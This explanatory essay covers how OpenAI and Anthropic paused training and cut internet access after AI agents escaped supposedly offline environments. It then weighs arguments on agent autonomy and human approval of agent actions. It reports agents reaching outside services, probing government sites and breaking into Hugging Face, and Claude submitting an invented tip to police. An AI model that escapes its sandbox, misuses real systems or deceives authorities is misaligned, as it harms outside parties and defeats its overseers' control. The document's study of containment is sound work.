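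On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other tool-based work on its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October.

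The two announced training pauses lasted less than a month in total, but OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It still went on to train larger models. In December 2026 its research chief, Mark Chen, said that outside evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. He was responding to one of those evaluators, which had complained about how little it could examine, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

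When OpenAI resumed training in October, it kept its most capable models off the internet. It had cut connections after July but kept some for measuring performance, recording activity and checking identities. Like the package server, these services were there for practical reasons and had no role in the agents' tasks. Each gave some limited internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents assigned by OpenAI to look for weaknesses found flaws in almost all of them. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it believes its safeguards are adequate.

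Browsing helps agents improve, so training them without a connection has a drawback. OpenAI therefore built an offline imitation of the internet with its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*. Agents can use apps there and work together. They should still learn some of what they would from browsing, though copied websites don't change as real ones do. Training on a replica might also make models more likely to mistake a real network for a simulated one, as some of Anthropic's models did.

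Anthropic made similar choices. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. On 9 October it restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude models had misused real websites, including government ones. In one test, Claude submitted an invented tip to the police, whose system marked it as spam. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company moved some evaluations offline and discontinued others.

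Customers kept their connections throughout. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. A day later OpenAI disclosed that its frontier training had no internet access. Companies have safety reasons to treat products and training differently, since released models have had more testing and run with safeguards that are often removed for research. They also have a commercial reason, because closing a training environment slows a company's own research, while removing the browser from a product could drive customers away.

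The pauses are therefore evidence against the strong version of the economic objection, that no competitive company would ever withhold anything useful. They fit a weaker version better, because OpenAI and Anthropic closed these environments only after their models had affected other people's systems, and they mostly did not restrict the products that earned money.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's concern also fits some of the record. Anthropic, for example, released a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in accepting failure, because that version was more usable. But despite competition, the two companies cut off internet access within weeks of each other, when either could have tried to gain from the other's delay.

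### Customers who want isolation

Some customers ask for a closed environment. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed a GPT-4 model for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. The model could read files there but could not learn from them or from the web. The agencies wanted isolation mainly to protect their secrets, but it also limits what the AI can affect.

A model on an isolated network cannot look up today's news, and someone has to bring in every software update. An intelligence agency can justify this inconvenience because a leak could do it much more harm, but a travel company would find it hard to justify. This kind of isolation also still lets the model interact with people.

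### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy, but they do not call for disconnecting every agent. At the lowest level in their scale, a model's output does not affect what the surrounding program does. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths in a program, selects tools, or decides whether to continue working. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that risks increase as people give up control, because one error can lead to others and users may trust an unsafe system too much.

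In 2023, ChatGPT's code interpreter could write and run new programs, but only in a sandbox with no network access. Claude Code can do the same on a programmer's own computer, where the limits depend on the user's settings. The environment determines how far the code's effects can spread. A rule against agents that write code would have banned the code interpreter, even though it was easy to contain. Regulating the constraints on an agent's environment would instead focus attention on the settings on the programmer's machine.

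Events in 2026 support the warning. About seventeen months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her colleagues worked. The agents were running code that nobody had reviewed, in an environment whose constraints failed.

The main reply is that autonomy makes agents useful. Mitchell and colleagues accept that an agent can help in more ways at each higher level of autonomy, because it needs less guidance. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Anthropic's data shows that this control can have little effect in practice, since a person who approves 97% of requests rarely changes what the agent does. Users can also undo a developer's restrictions. About half of the people using Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough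 to allow almost anything.

Human control may work better when agents ask for approval less often. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those users may have preferred a different design, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they caught more dangers, but it suggests that they were reading the plans. Checking one plan also interrupts the work far less than checking a hundred commands, which gives users less reason to turn the checks off.
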